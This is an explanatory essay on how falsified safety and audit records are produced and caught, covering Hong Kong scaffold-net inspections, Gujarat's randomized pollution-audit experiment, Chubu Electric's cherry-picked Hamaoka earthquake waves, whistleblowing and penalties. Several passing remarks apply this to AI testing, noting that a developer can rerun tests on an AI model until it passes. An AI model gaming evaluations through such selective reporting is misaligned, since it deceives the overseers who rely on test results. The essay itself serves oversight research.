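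The notice could be very specific. One morning in October, a surveyor from the unit sent a WhatsApp message to Will Power Architects, the consultant that was supposed to supervise Prestige, saying she would come the next afternoon to check the specification and fire resistance of the old and new netting. A director of Prestige then received a message, marked as not public, about checking which nets to use if the unit wanted to burn some. HK01's *房屋局測量師向工程顧問預告查棚網* (2026) dates the visit to 28 October 2025, but the site's other report of the same hearing dates a netting test to 28 October 2024, and one of the dates may be wrong. The subcontractor did not start buying the cheap nets until July 2025, so a visit in 2024 could not have found them.

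Ku defended giving advance notice. He had inspected the estate ten times and arranged eight of the visits beforehand, so that the registered inspector, a professional whom the consultant employed, would be there to explain site conditions. The Standard's *Inspector defends advance notice for site checks at Wang Fuk Court hearing* reports that he also said the scaffolding was very large and the unit did not disclose in advance where it would look. 星島頭條's *宏福苑聽證｜杜淦堃批獨立審查組監管只靠睇文件* (2026) reports that Dawes said there was no evidence that anyone profited from the appointments.

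Ku reasonably said that someone needs to be on site, but an inspector can arrange that without giving a day's warning. An assistant director of the Buildings Department, which had delegated the supervision to the unit, said her own department uses a computer system to pick the floors and does not tell the contractor which ones. Staff look at the site first and only then ask the contractor to help cut the netting, according to HK01's *宏福苑｜屋宇署：查棚網應不會「通水」*. The contractor still learns of the test, but probably too late to replace nets high up on a tower. The assistant director could not explain why her department had never audited the unit's work under the mandatory building inspection scheme.

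### Retesting the object itself

A retest can expose a false record that looks perfect. New tests of the Korean control cable exposed false records at two more reactors. Researchers in Gujarat used independent repeat measurements, known as backchecks, to check the auditors who had made the first ones. But a fire test destroys the specimen, so an inspector can burn only a few pieces of net and has to assume that the rest are the same.

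She also can't repeat the test on a piece that has burned, which makes a failure easy to explain away. In October 2024 the unit's surveyors held a lighter to a piece of netting at Wang Fuk Court for about 15 seconds. It caught fire and burned for another ten seconds until someone blew it out, although the certificate required the flame to last less than four seconds. The contractor then cut another piece from the roof, and two more tests at an angle with less wind went better, HK01 reports. The next day Ku reported that the tests gave no sign that the netting was substandard. Three weeks later the unit's staff burned 12 more small pieces and found no particular problem.

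Ku told the inquiry that dirt on used netting can catch fire and that one failure would not necessarily justify replacing all of it. This could be right. Suppose that sound but dirty netting fails such a test 5% of the time, and bad netting 80% of the time. The chance of one failure followed by two passes is then 4.5% for sound netting and 3.2% for bad netting, so the three results would hardly help to tell them apart. But the contractor chose the second piece and the conditions were gentler, so the two passes were weaker evidence than in this calculation. Laboratory tests on randomly chosen pieces would have resolved the doubt better.

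According to HK01, Prestige also gave the inquiry a video of the test that left out the ten seconds of burning, which the inquiry called shocking. The unit had filmed the test itself, so its footage could be compared with Prestige's video.

To reduce the loss from destructive tests, inspectors can cut each specimen in two, test one half and seal the other for a second laboratory in case of a dispute. They can also combine a quick, harmless measurement of many items with a thorough test of a few, as nuclear inspectors do. Timing matters when material will become hard to reach, so the IAEA requires inspectors to verify spent reactor fuel before the operator puts it into storage casks. Computer tests are not destructive, so an outside tester can rerun a test on the same AI model.

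Since the Wang Fuk Court fire, Hong Kong has required laboratory tests of scaffolding nets before they are installed. The Buildings Department also began random tests of installed nets in early 2026. The Standard's *Around 100 buildings reinstall scaffold nets after passing fire safety test* says that about 100 buildings later reported passing the laboratory test and reinstalling their nets, and that officials found one building that had put up nets before testing them. At Wang Fuk Court, cheap nets went up after a typhoon, months into the work. Tests before installation would not have caught that replacement, and only random tests of installed nets could.

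### How large a penalty has to be

Detection alone does not make falsification unprofitable. If a company gains *G* by falsifying a record and pays a penalty *F* with probability *p*, it can expect no profit when

*pF* ≥ *G*

To deter falsification, the penalty must be at least 2.5 times the gain if the probability of detection is 40%, and about 1.5 times if it is 65%. A sample of 50 Korean components has an 18% chance of including a forgery, which would require a penalty of about 5.6 times the gain. These figures assume that the overseer punishes everyone she catches, so the true multiple is usually higher. They also assume that the company weighs risks rationally and can pay the fine.

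The gain from using cheaper nets at Wang Fuk Court was small. According to HK01, the subcontractor's supplier charged HK$100 for a flame-retardant net and HK$54 for an ordinary one, so buying 4,500 ordinary nets saved about HK$207,000 on a contract worth more than HK$330 million. With a 40% chance of detection, a penalty of about HK$520,000 would have cancelled the gain. But a contractor who expects a warning before every visit may put the chance at 1%, and the penalty would then have to be HK$20.7 million. An overseer would probably find it easier to stop announcing visits than to raise fines forty-fold.

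In September 2026 the Buildings Department brought 259 charges against Prestige, Will Power and four individuals, including charges of permitting the use of defective materials, according to the government notice *涉宏福苑維修 四人兩公司被檢控* (2026). The Standard's *Independent inquiry condemns contractor and consultant over deadly Wang Fuk Court fire* reports that prosecutors have also charged both companies with manslaughter. The penalties could be far larger than the saving on the nets, but the investigation that led to the charges came after the fire, so a contractor who thinks a fire very unlikely will give the penalties little weight.

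*Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, reports a randomised experiment on the effect of making audits more likely. More than 600 Indonesian villages were about to build roads with public money. Before construction, a randomly chosen group of them learned that government auditors would certainly audit their projects, while the usual chance was about 4%. After construction, independent engineers dug samples out of the roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. Olken compared the resulting cost estimates with the villages' reported spending. The share of spending that was missing was eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

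Advance notice did no harm there because it came before construction, and nobody could swap a finished road overnight as a contractor can swap a net. Some money still went missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Even when an audit is certain, the auditors may miss the false entry, or they may find it and nobody is punished.

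## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Unlike the government auditors in Olken's Indonesian experiment, private auditors usually depend on the companies they check for future work. The company chooses them, pays their fee and can hire someone else next year. This arrangement is common in financial accounting, food safety and environmental certification, and AI developers have the same power over the outside testers they hire. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a regulator takes this power away from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

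### How a client influences an auditor without a bribe

Strict auditors can lose business even if everyone is honest. Suppose strict and lenient auditors each have 50 of a region's 100 plants. Strict auditors fail 60% of the plants they visit and lenient ones fail 10%, and all of them believe their own figures. Plants keep an auditor who passes them and replace one who fails them, and the replacement is equally likely to be strict or lenient. After a year the strict auditors have about 38 plants, and in the long run they have only about 14. By then the overall failure rate has fallen from 35% to 17%, even though the plants are no cleaner and the auditors haven't changed their methods.

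Auditors can also see which other auditors keep their clients. Duflo and colleagues point out that a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win new clients as well as keep old ones. An auditor can also save money by not measuring anything. If the auditor and the plant both expect the report to show a pass, sampling and laboratory tests only raise the price. Plants in Gujarat reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably never took all the samples they reported.

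Gujarat, whose High Court created the audit scheme in 1996, already had rules against such behaviour. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator considered the reports useless and hardly reviewed them, so auditors had little to fear. A legislature could instead make auditors liable to the people who rely on their reports, and clients could still choose and pay them.

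Researchers have found signs of the same pressure in credit rating, where the company that issues a bond often pays for its rating. Strobl and Xia (cited by Duflo and colleagues) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The study was observational, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate.

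### The experiment in Gujarat

The researchers worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. They studied all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to file yearly audits. Most were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under both systems, an auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke.

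For each of the 233 plants, the researchers picked an auditor at random from audit firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the readings by visiting unannounced, typically ten days later, and measuring the same pollutants at the same place. The auditors knew about the backchecks, but in the first year, 2009, no one had specified a penalty for a mismatch.

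In 2010 the researchers began to pay auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

They averaged the results for six water pollutants and for three air pollutants separately, then averaged the two figures. If an auditor reported 100 where the backcheck found 160, and the standard deviation was 120, his score for that pollutant was −0.5. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000. Because positive and negative differences cancel in this formula, an auditor could make up for understating one pollutant by overstating another.

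Late in the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not expect the backchecks, and the results did not affect their pay. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 plants from both groups.

### False reports and emissions

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while the backchecks found only 19% in that range. If good emission control had caused this clustering, it would have appeared in the backchecks too. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the backcheckers found. They had no reason to hide low pollution, so they had probably made up figures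 just below the limit without measuring.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the backcheck readings met the standard. The share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher, so the auditors had reported about two-thirds of the violations as compliant. The table shows the effects of the new rules, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the paper. Some effects are in standard deviations (SD) of the backcheck readings, so that pollutants measured in different units can be compared.

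| Outcome | Effect of the new rules | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance | −23 percentage points | −31 to −16 |
| False reports of narrow compliance (75–100% of the limit) | −19 percentage points | −25 to −12 |
| Auditors' readings relative to backchecks | +0.21 SD | 0.07 to 0.35 |
| Emissions, all pollutants | −0.21 SD | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Emissions, water pollutants | −0.30 SD | −0.61 to 0.01 |
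| Emissions, air pollutants | −0.05 SD | −0.16 to 0.06 |
| Emission readings within the limit | +3 percentage points | −3 to 8 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Plants' preparation for audits probably explains little of the original gap between audits and backchecks. Plants knew when the auditor would come and could run their filters that day, whereas the backchecks were unannounced. But plants under the new rules also knew the date, and their gap was only about five points.

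About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the worst polluters had the most reason not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to make the plants that filed resemble the whole sample, the estimated reduction in false reports shrank from 23 to 19 percentage points.

The evidence on emissions is weaker. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely significant. They argue that the high readings were real, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also high. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network the four economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction in emissions, but this figure is no more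 certain than the estimate it is based on.

Emissions seem to have fallen only at the dirtiest plants, which is why the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties may explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading of up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest audit.

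### Which change made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and backchecks together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They considered the sample too small to test each one separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would get more work even if a central fund paid them.

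Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules (standard error 2.2), so it is unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest firms. Extra income can't have made the auditors more honest either, because it would have affected their work at both kinds of plant. The comparison with backchecks is less conclusive for these firms. The new rules raised their readings relative to the backchecks by 0.15 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10.

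Paying for accuracy probably had an effect of its own. When it began in 2010, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, with a standard error of 0.09. But this is a comparison over time, so something else that changed at the start of the year could explain the rise. The fear of backchecks may also have helped. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules when one such plant they audited had recently been backchecked, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

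Higher fees alone would probably have done little, because an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money or give some of it back to the client. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

### Gujarat after the experiment

In January 2015 the board adopted a revised scheme with random allocation of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie, a funder of the study. J-PAL describes software, introduced in March 2015, that assigns auditors at random, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can choose who audits a plant. Random allocation continued until at least 2020, when the board announced it for that year's audits, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders*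 (2020).

It is less clear whether the audits remained accurate. India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined 26 of the scheme's reports from 2017 to 2019, on large sites such as power stations and refineries. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, it described mismatches between the auditors' figures for chimney emissions and those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. The mismatches do not show which figures were wrong, and emissions can change between visits. But the auditors calculated the total quantity of pollution in only six of the reports and got it wrong in five of those, and the board had not raised the missing figures with them.

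The eastern state of Odisha adopted a similar system for moderately polluting industries. Under an order by the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), the board picks each auditor at random and pays for the audit, while plants pay the board a yearly fee, which is 25,000 rupees for larger plants. In return, plants that submit an audit are exempt from routine inspections. The exemption could save the board a lot of work, but it also removes a second set of measurements to compare with the auditor's.

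India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, but also let companies hire auditors themselves to check their own compliance, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit, but leave payment to later government guidelines. Debadityo Sinha, who leads work on climate and ecosystems at Vidhi Legal, told Mongabay-India that the agency in charge of the auditors could give in to industry or government if it was not independent. The government gave that role to the National Productivity Council, which comes under the department for promoting industry and has the commerce minister as its president, according to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity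 Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*.

### Objections, and how far the result extends to safety tests

A blogger, gulzar05 (2015), called the old Gujarat system a straw man. He found it unsurprising that independent auditors did better than those the plants chose and paid, and noted that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. The old system was the law in Gujarat, though, and its basic arrangement is common elsewhere. Still, the objection limits what one can infer from the 80% reduction, because a similar reform would have fewer false reports to prevent in an industry where most auditors already take the measurements they report.

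Honest audits also cost more. The central fund paid almost twice the old average price, and the backchecks added to the cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a benefit of $7,300 per plant and a total cost of $1,300, which includes the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out the cost of running the equipment.

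An auditor chosen at random may know less about the plant. This matters little for waste water, which auditors sample by a standard procedure, but an accountant may need months to understand a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years in such cases. Some safety tests also need equipment that even a testing firm may lack, as with the Korean reactor cable. If only two or three laboratories can do a test, choosing one at random achieves little, but the regulator could still pay the laboratory and receive its results directly.

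Companies might also cooperate less with an auditor they did not choose. In Gujarat, plants under the new rules filed about as many audits as the others, but plants that failed to file risked closure. A pollution auditor also needs little more than access to a pipe and a chimney, while someone tracing a maintenance record needs staff to find and explain files, and those staff can be slow or forgetful without openly refusing.

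Backchecks are much easier for pollution than for many safety tests, because a plant emits smoke every day, while a fire test destroys the specimen. They also work best on auditors who report often. If each report has a 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance that at least one of them is checked. A laboratory that falsifies a single cable test has only a 20% chance of a backcheck, so the penalty would have to be correspondingly larger. The auditor would also have to choose the specimen, because even an honest laboratory can produce a misleading result if the manufacturer supplies a special one, as Celotex did with its fire-resistant boards.

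The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. A regulator could make this harder by also choosing the backcheckers at random and occasionally having a second team repeat their measurements.

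## Falsification found by insiders: the Hamaoka nuclear plant

Even an auditor the company did not choose or pay can check only the results she knows about. Chubu Electric, a Japanese utility, simulated thousands of earthquake waves for its Hamaoka nuclear plant and showed the regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), only the ones that suited the company. The NRA reviewed these calculations for eight years and accepted them. In February 2025, it learned from a whistleblower that Chubu had selected them.

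### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquake waves

Hamaoka lies on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, where a very large earthquake is likely at some point. Chubu shut down the plant's working reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster. To restart reactors 3 and 4, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face, known as the design-basis ground motion. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) points out that a lower estimate can make reinforcement cheaper and quicker. In September 2023 the NRA broadly approved an estimate of 1,200 gal (about 1.2 times the acceleration due to gravity), according to Gulf News' *Japanese nuclear plant faces scrutiny over potentially underestimated earthquake risks*.

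Part of the estimate came from a method that builds up the shaking of a large earthquake from many simulated small ones. Random numbers set details such as the point on each patch of the fault where the waves start, so every run gives a different wave. In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it had calculated 20 waves with different random numbers and taken the one nearest their average as the "representative wave". To find the nearest, engineers calculated how strongly structures with different natural periods would respond to each wave in two horizontal directions and vertically, then added up the differences from the average of the 20.

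In its interim report to the regulator of 31 March 2026, the company described what its staff had done. From 2012 at the latest, they calculated many sets of 20 waves, for example 100 sets, found the representative wave in each, and picked the set they preferred. The wave they reported was the nearest to the average of its set, but the regulator didn't know about the other sets.

In May 2018 the NRA asked Chubu to include an earthquake on a fault called A-17, which runs close to the site, and to assume that earthquakes could start less than 8 kilometres deep. Chubu chose 5 kilometres and had to recalculate. None of the new sets had a suitable representative wave, so the staff copied all the waves, some 2,000 in the report's example, into a spreadsheet and looked for ones that stayed within the existing design limits. They chose one of these and selected 19 others around it so that the chosen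 wave would be the nearest to the average. They later did the same for earthquakes on several faults at once, but first checked the chosen wave with the engineers who designed the plant's equipment and buildings.

The regulator's file contained 225 representative waves. By March 2026, Chubu had confirmed from its contractor's reports that staff had picked among many sets in at least 105 cases and had chosen the wave first in at least three. Another 40 waves reused the random numbers of a related case, and the company could not classify the remaining 77. Chubu's summary slides show that 37 of the 40 derived from waves staff had selected in one of these two ways. In interviews, staff said they had chosen the wave first in 80 cases. The three confirmed cases and the 77 unclassified ones also total 80, but this may be a coincidence, and the company drew no conclusion from it.

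A committee of outside lawyers appointed by the company found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). It did not have enough material to decide on the other 17. The committee also counted false explanations and concealment, so the totals of 108 and 208 are not directly comparable.

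### Why the documents looked right

The regulator could have checked every figure Chubu submitted without finding a mistake. A reviewer who recalculated the average of the 20 waves and measured each wave's distance from it would have arrived at the same representative wave as the company. This was true even when staff had chosen the wave first, because they had arranged the other 19 to produce that result.

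The contractor's reports left out the results for the waves that Chubu rejected, so even Chubu could not reconstruct each choice. Chubu had also given the contractor many of its instructions in meetings and emails, and kept no written reasons for its choices. But the reports contained notes on how the staff had selected the waves, including a note that they had swapped waves within a set. A reviewer who read those notes would have had good reason to ask how many waves there had been.

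After the scandal, Chubu looked for similar cases in the rest of its application for reactor 4. Staff compared about 44,000 pages of review documents with the technical reports behind them, and searched about 78,000 pages of those reports for improper instructions. They had found nothing by March 2026. The company acknowledged that such a search can't detect misconduct that left no trace in the reports.

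Chubu's own checks were weak. In June 2018, after the NRA complained about missing evidence, the civil engineering department appointed an experienced specialist from outside the earthquake team to check its documents. But no rule required the person who approved a document to confirm that staff had acted on the specialist's comments. The company's internal nuclear auditors mainly checked whether staff followed the rules, and the rules didn't cover in detail how to choose a wave. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, said that such specialised data may have escaped proper oversight within the company (The Japan News, *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data*, 2026).

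### How far selection can shift a result

The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. If the strength of the simulated waves is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a company that calculated 20 waves and reported the weakest would report a strength of about 81 on average. Each additional wave would lower the expected minimum by less. The weakest of 1,000 waves would have a strength of about 68, and the weakest of 30,000 about 59.

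Chubu's staff could not report the weakest wave, because the reported wave had to be near the average of the 20 they submitted. If they calculated 100 sets and picked the one with the weakest representative wave, its strength would be about 94. If they instead chose the wave first, they could take the tenth-weakest of all 2,000 waves, with a strength of about 74, and group it with the nine weaker waves and ten slightly stronger ones. Real waves differ in many ways at once, so the effect at Hamaoka may have been smaller. In March 2026 Chubu said it had not yet established what a proper calculation would have given.

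The regulator could have detected such a selection by running the calculation itself with new random numbers. In this example, the average of 20 randomly generated waves would lie between about 96 and 104 in 95% of cases. An average of 74 could not arise by chance, while an average of 95 could do so once, but hardly a hundred times. The check would take some work, because the regulator would need the company's model of each fault and software to run it.

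An easier safeguard would be for the regulator to choose the random numbers after the company has fixed its model. The company could still calculate as many sets as it liked, but it would have to report the set produced with the regulator's numbers, and anyone could check that it had by repeating the calculation.

Selection works just as well for tests with a simple pass mark. A product with a 7% chance of passing any one test has a 77% chance of passing at least one of 20, and the same is true of an AI model that its developer can test repeatedly.

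### Warnings inside the company

According to Chubu's interim report, someone in the civil engineering department objected in August 2018 that the review documents did not explain how staff selected the representative waves. Colleagues then raised the problem repeatedly, and some said the documents should describe what staff were really doing. The company changed nothing, and five months after the first objection it gave the NRA the false description of 20 waves.

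Other accounts date the warnings differently. *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (World Nuclear News, 2026) summarises the outside committee's findings and reports that whistleblowers raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, which senior management dismissed. Japan Today reported in spring 2026 that the company had received several whistleblower reports since 2018. The company's own report describes objections within one department, and the later dates may refer to more formal complaints.

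The committee did not directly link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). But it found that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team because the review was taking so long. Objecting to the wave selection therefore also meant objecting to the schedule.

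The journalist Takaaki Ishii argued in a Sankei newspaper column that the regulator shared some of the blame. He noted that, according to the committee, Chubu considered some of the NRA's demands to account for very large and improbable earthquakes unrealistic. This may explain why the staff felt justified, but Chubu could have objected during the review instead of appearing to comply.

### From the tip to the proof

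The whistleblower used a reporting channel provided by Japan's nuclear reactor law, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. The whistleblower reported that Chubu might have used data different from what it had presented. The NRA contacted the company on 15 May 2025. After a first meeting on 21 May, Chubu staff told the president that they could answer the regulator's technical questions, but did not mention any suspicion of misconduct.

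Over the next five months, Chubu's staff explained their method to the NRA in three more meetings. At the last one, on 30 October, the NRA asked for the contracts and the contractor's original reports. In late November the civil engineering department admitted to the company's compliance office that it could not reasonably explain what those reports contained. Chubu told the NRA on 18 December, ten months after the tip. The NRA suspended its review, and Chubu made the case public on 5 January 2026.

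The NRA normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept these meetings quiet to protect the whistleblower and investigate carefully. The delay gave Chubu time to change its data. NRA inspectors began an on-site inspection in January 2026, and in July the NRA's secretariat reported that Chubu had collected and rewritten data after the first meetings, affecting 69 of the 225 cases. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up. Inspectors also found that the company had kept almost no records when it set the ground motion, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

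If the NRA had collected the contractor's reports and copied the data on the first day, Chubu's staff would have had less chance to rewrite anything. The NRA's sudden request to explain calculations it had already approved made the company suspect a whistleblower, as an unannounced inspection might have. The NRA could have made an inspection less conspicuous by asking several utilities for the same records at once.

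Yamanaka told AP (2026) that safety was primarily the operator's responsibility and that the fabrication was "a serious challenge to safety regulation". That is fair, but it does not explain why the regulator asked for the contractor's reports only after the tip, even though they were the best evidence of how Chubu had obtained its results.

### What the falsification cost Chubu

Chubu published the outside committee's report on 14 September 2026 and announced that Hayashi and Katsuno would resign. On 25 September it said it had withdrawn its applications to restart the two reactors. Jiji Press reported in Japanese that, according to the NRA, no operator had ever withdrawn an application because of its own misconduct before. Yamanaka had said the NRA might reject the applications, but it had not yet decided when Chubu withdrew them. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, had earlier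 demanded their immediate rejection. Chubu still plans to apply again.

In October the company announced a special loss of about 380 billion yen, according to *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). It expected to lose 21.5 billion yen over the year instead of making a profit of 160 billion. The special loss was a write-down of assets, not a fine. The company had to take it because it no longer knew when it could restart the reactors, and it also expected to spend more on safety.

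On 6 November the industry ministry ordered Chubu to improve its operations and submit a plan to prevent further misconduct, as The Straits Times reported in *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. The company submitted the plan on 26 November, along with penalties for 13 people. It asked two employees to resign, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. Katsuno, president when the misconduct occurred, was asked to voluntarily return half of six months' pay, and a former head of the civil engineering department has to return half of two years' pay. Hayashi received no penalty because the company had not confirmed that he was directly involved, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

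The NRA had not yet imposed its own sanction at the start of December 2026. On 1 December, Xinhua reported in Chinese, citing Japanese media, that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year.

Most of the cost therefore came from losing the restart, and fell on the company and its shareholders. An engineer deciding in 2018 whether to join in the selection had far more reason to think about his managers' anger over the delay than about an asset write-down eight years later.

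### Tips compared with audits

Insiders also exposed several of the other falsifications described so far. An anonymous tip revealed the South Korean cable falsification, and a telephone call started the investigation of the forged blowout preventer chart. But auditors found the overdue engine work at Air India Express without a tip. A handful of well-known cases can't show whether tips or audits catch more falsification.

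Surveys of ordinary workplace fraud give some idea of how such cases come to light. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body based in the United States, collects cases from its members every two years. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%. About half of the tips came from employees.

The survey covers only frauds that someone detected, so these percentages do not give the chance that a tip or an audit will expose a fraud. Out of 1,000 falsified safety records, the ratio of tips to internal audits would be the same whether they exposed 43 and 14 records or 430 and 140. The share of cases exposed by tips also depends on how much companies audit. If they stopped auditing, that share would rise even if nobody became more willing to speak up.

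Most of the frauds in the survey also harm the employer, for example when an employee steals money or takes a bribe, so the employer wants to hear about them. But an engineer who reports falsified safety data may delay a project that his managers and colleagues depend on. Tips about safety data could therefore be much rarer, or go more often to a regulator or a newspaper.

A falsification is also more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 20 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 87%, compared with 26% if only three know. At Hamaoka the falsification lasted about 13 years before an outside report stopped it, although several employees had objected internally. Their decisions about reporting it were probably not independent, since each could see that the company had ignored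 the others.

A tip and an audit also serve different purposes. The Hamaoka whistleblower told the NRA where to look, and the contractor's reports supplied the proof. The NRA might never have asked for those reports without the tip, but if it had only had the tip, Chubu could have gone on explaining its method in meetings.

### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Potential whistleblowers have good reason to be afraid. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee claimed to have been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. The figure excludes employees who stayed anonymous, who may fare better.

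Anonymity is harder to preserve in specialised work. If only five engineers know how the company chose a wave, a regulator who asks about it narrows the company's search for the whistleblower to those five. A law against dismissing whistleblowers helps only if they can prove why they lost their jobs, and it can't easily prevent a manager from giving them dull work or passing them over for promotion. Chubu's November plan includes stronger internal whistleblowing, but its staff had already spoken up internally. For the plan to work, someone outside the civil engineering department would have to receive the complaints and be able to stop a submission to the regulator.

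Rewards seem to make employees more willing to report fraud. In the United States, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare may differ in other ways. For example, more employees may see the false bills.

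A similar scheme would have paid the Hamaoka whistleblower nothing, because the government had lost no money that it could recover. A regulator could instead pay a fixed sum or a share of a fine. Rewards can tempt people to report weak suspicions, or to wait for a larger reward while a fraud grows. A fixed sum would remove the incentive to wait. To discourage weak reports, the regulator could withhold payment until it found proof in records such as the contractor's reports.

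## Penalties for operators and contractors

A whistleblower's reward is usually a share of what the defendant must pay, which depends on which wrong the court is punishing. One false record can involve a false statement, a missed test, and harm to people or property. Each must be proved differently, often against a different defendant.

### The false statement, the missed test and the harm

In September 2025 a court in Brisbane, Australia, fined a company director A$4,000 for recording that coal mine workers had undergone health assessments when they had not, according to OWHSP, Queensland's work safety prosecutor. A month later the court fined a company A$32,500 for failing to arrange assessments for two men before they started work. OWHSP names neither defendant, but the two cases probably concern the same company. OWHSP lists investigation costs of A$1,210.67 in both, and Resources Review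 reports that, according to the mine safety regulator's investigation, a director of the fined company had falsified health reports.

The director's offence was to make entries that he knew were false or misleading. The equivalent US offence also requires intent. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2017) with Justin Hubbard, a supervisor who swapped soil samples at a contaminated shipyard, prosecutors have to prove that he knowingly falsified a record, intending to impede or influence an investigation or the proper administration of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. They don't have to prove that the soil was dangerous or that anyone fell ill. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 or twice the gain or loss. Prosecutors can charge whoever made the entry, however junior. In the United States they can usually charge the employer too,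 if the employee acted within the job and partly for the employer's benefit.

A missed test is easier to prove, because the defendant's state of mind matters much less. The Queensland company broke its duty when two men started work without an assessment, and the prosecutor's summary of the case does not mention falsification. The defendant is whoever had the duty to get the test done, normally a company. But a company that runs every test and lies about the results may escape this charge, unless it also had a duty to meet the standard.

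A Florida roofing contractor also faced separate penalties for exposing workers to falls and for lying about it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *St. Johns construction contractor fined for lying to US Department of Labor* (2022) reports that he paid $50,000 for a false statement to safety inspectors. The inspectors' agency had proposed penalties of $199,178 for the fall hazards.

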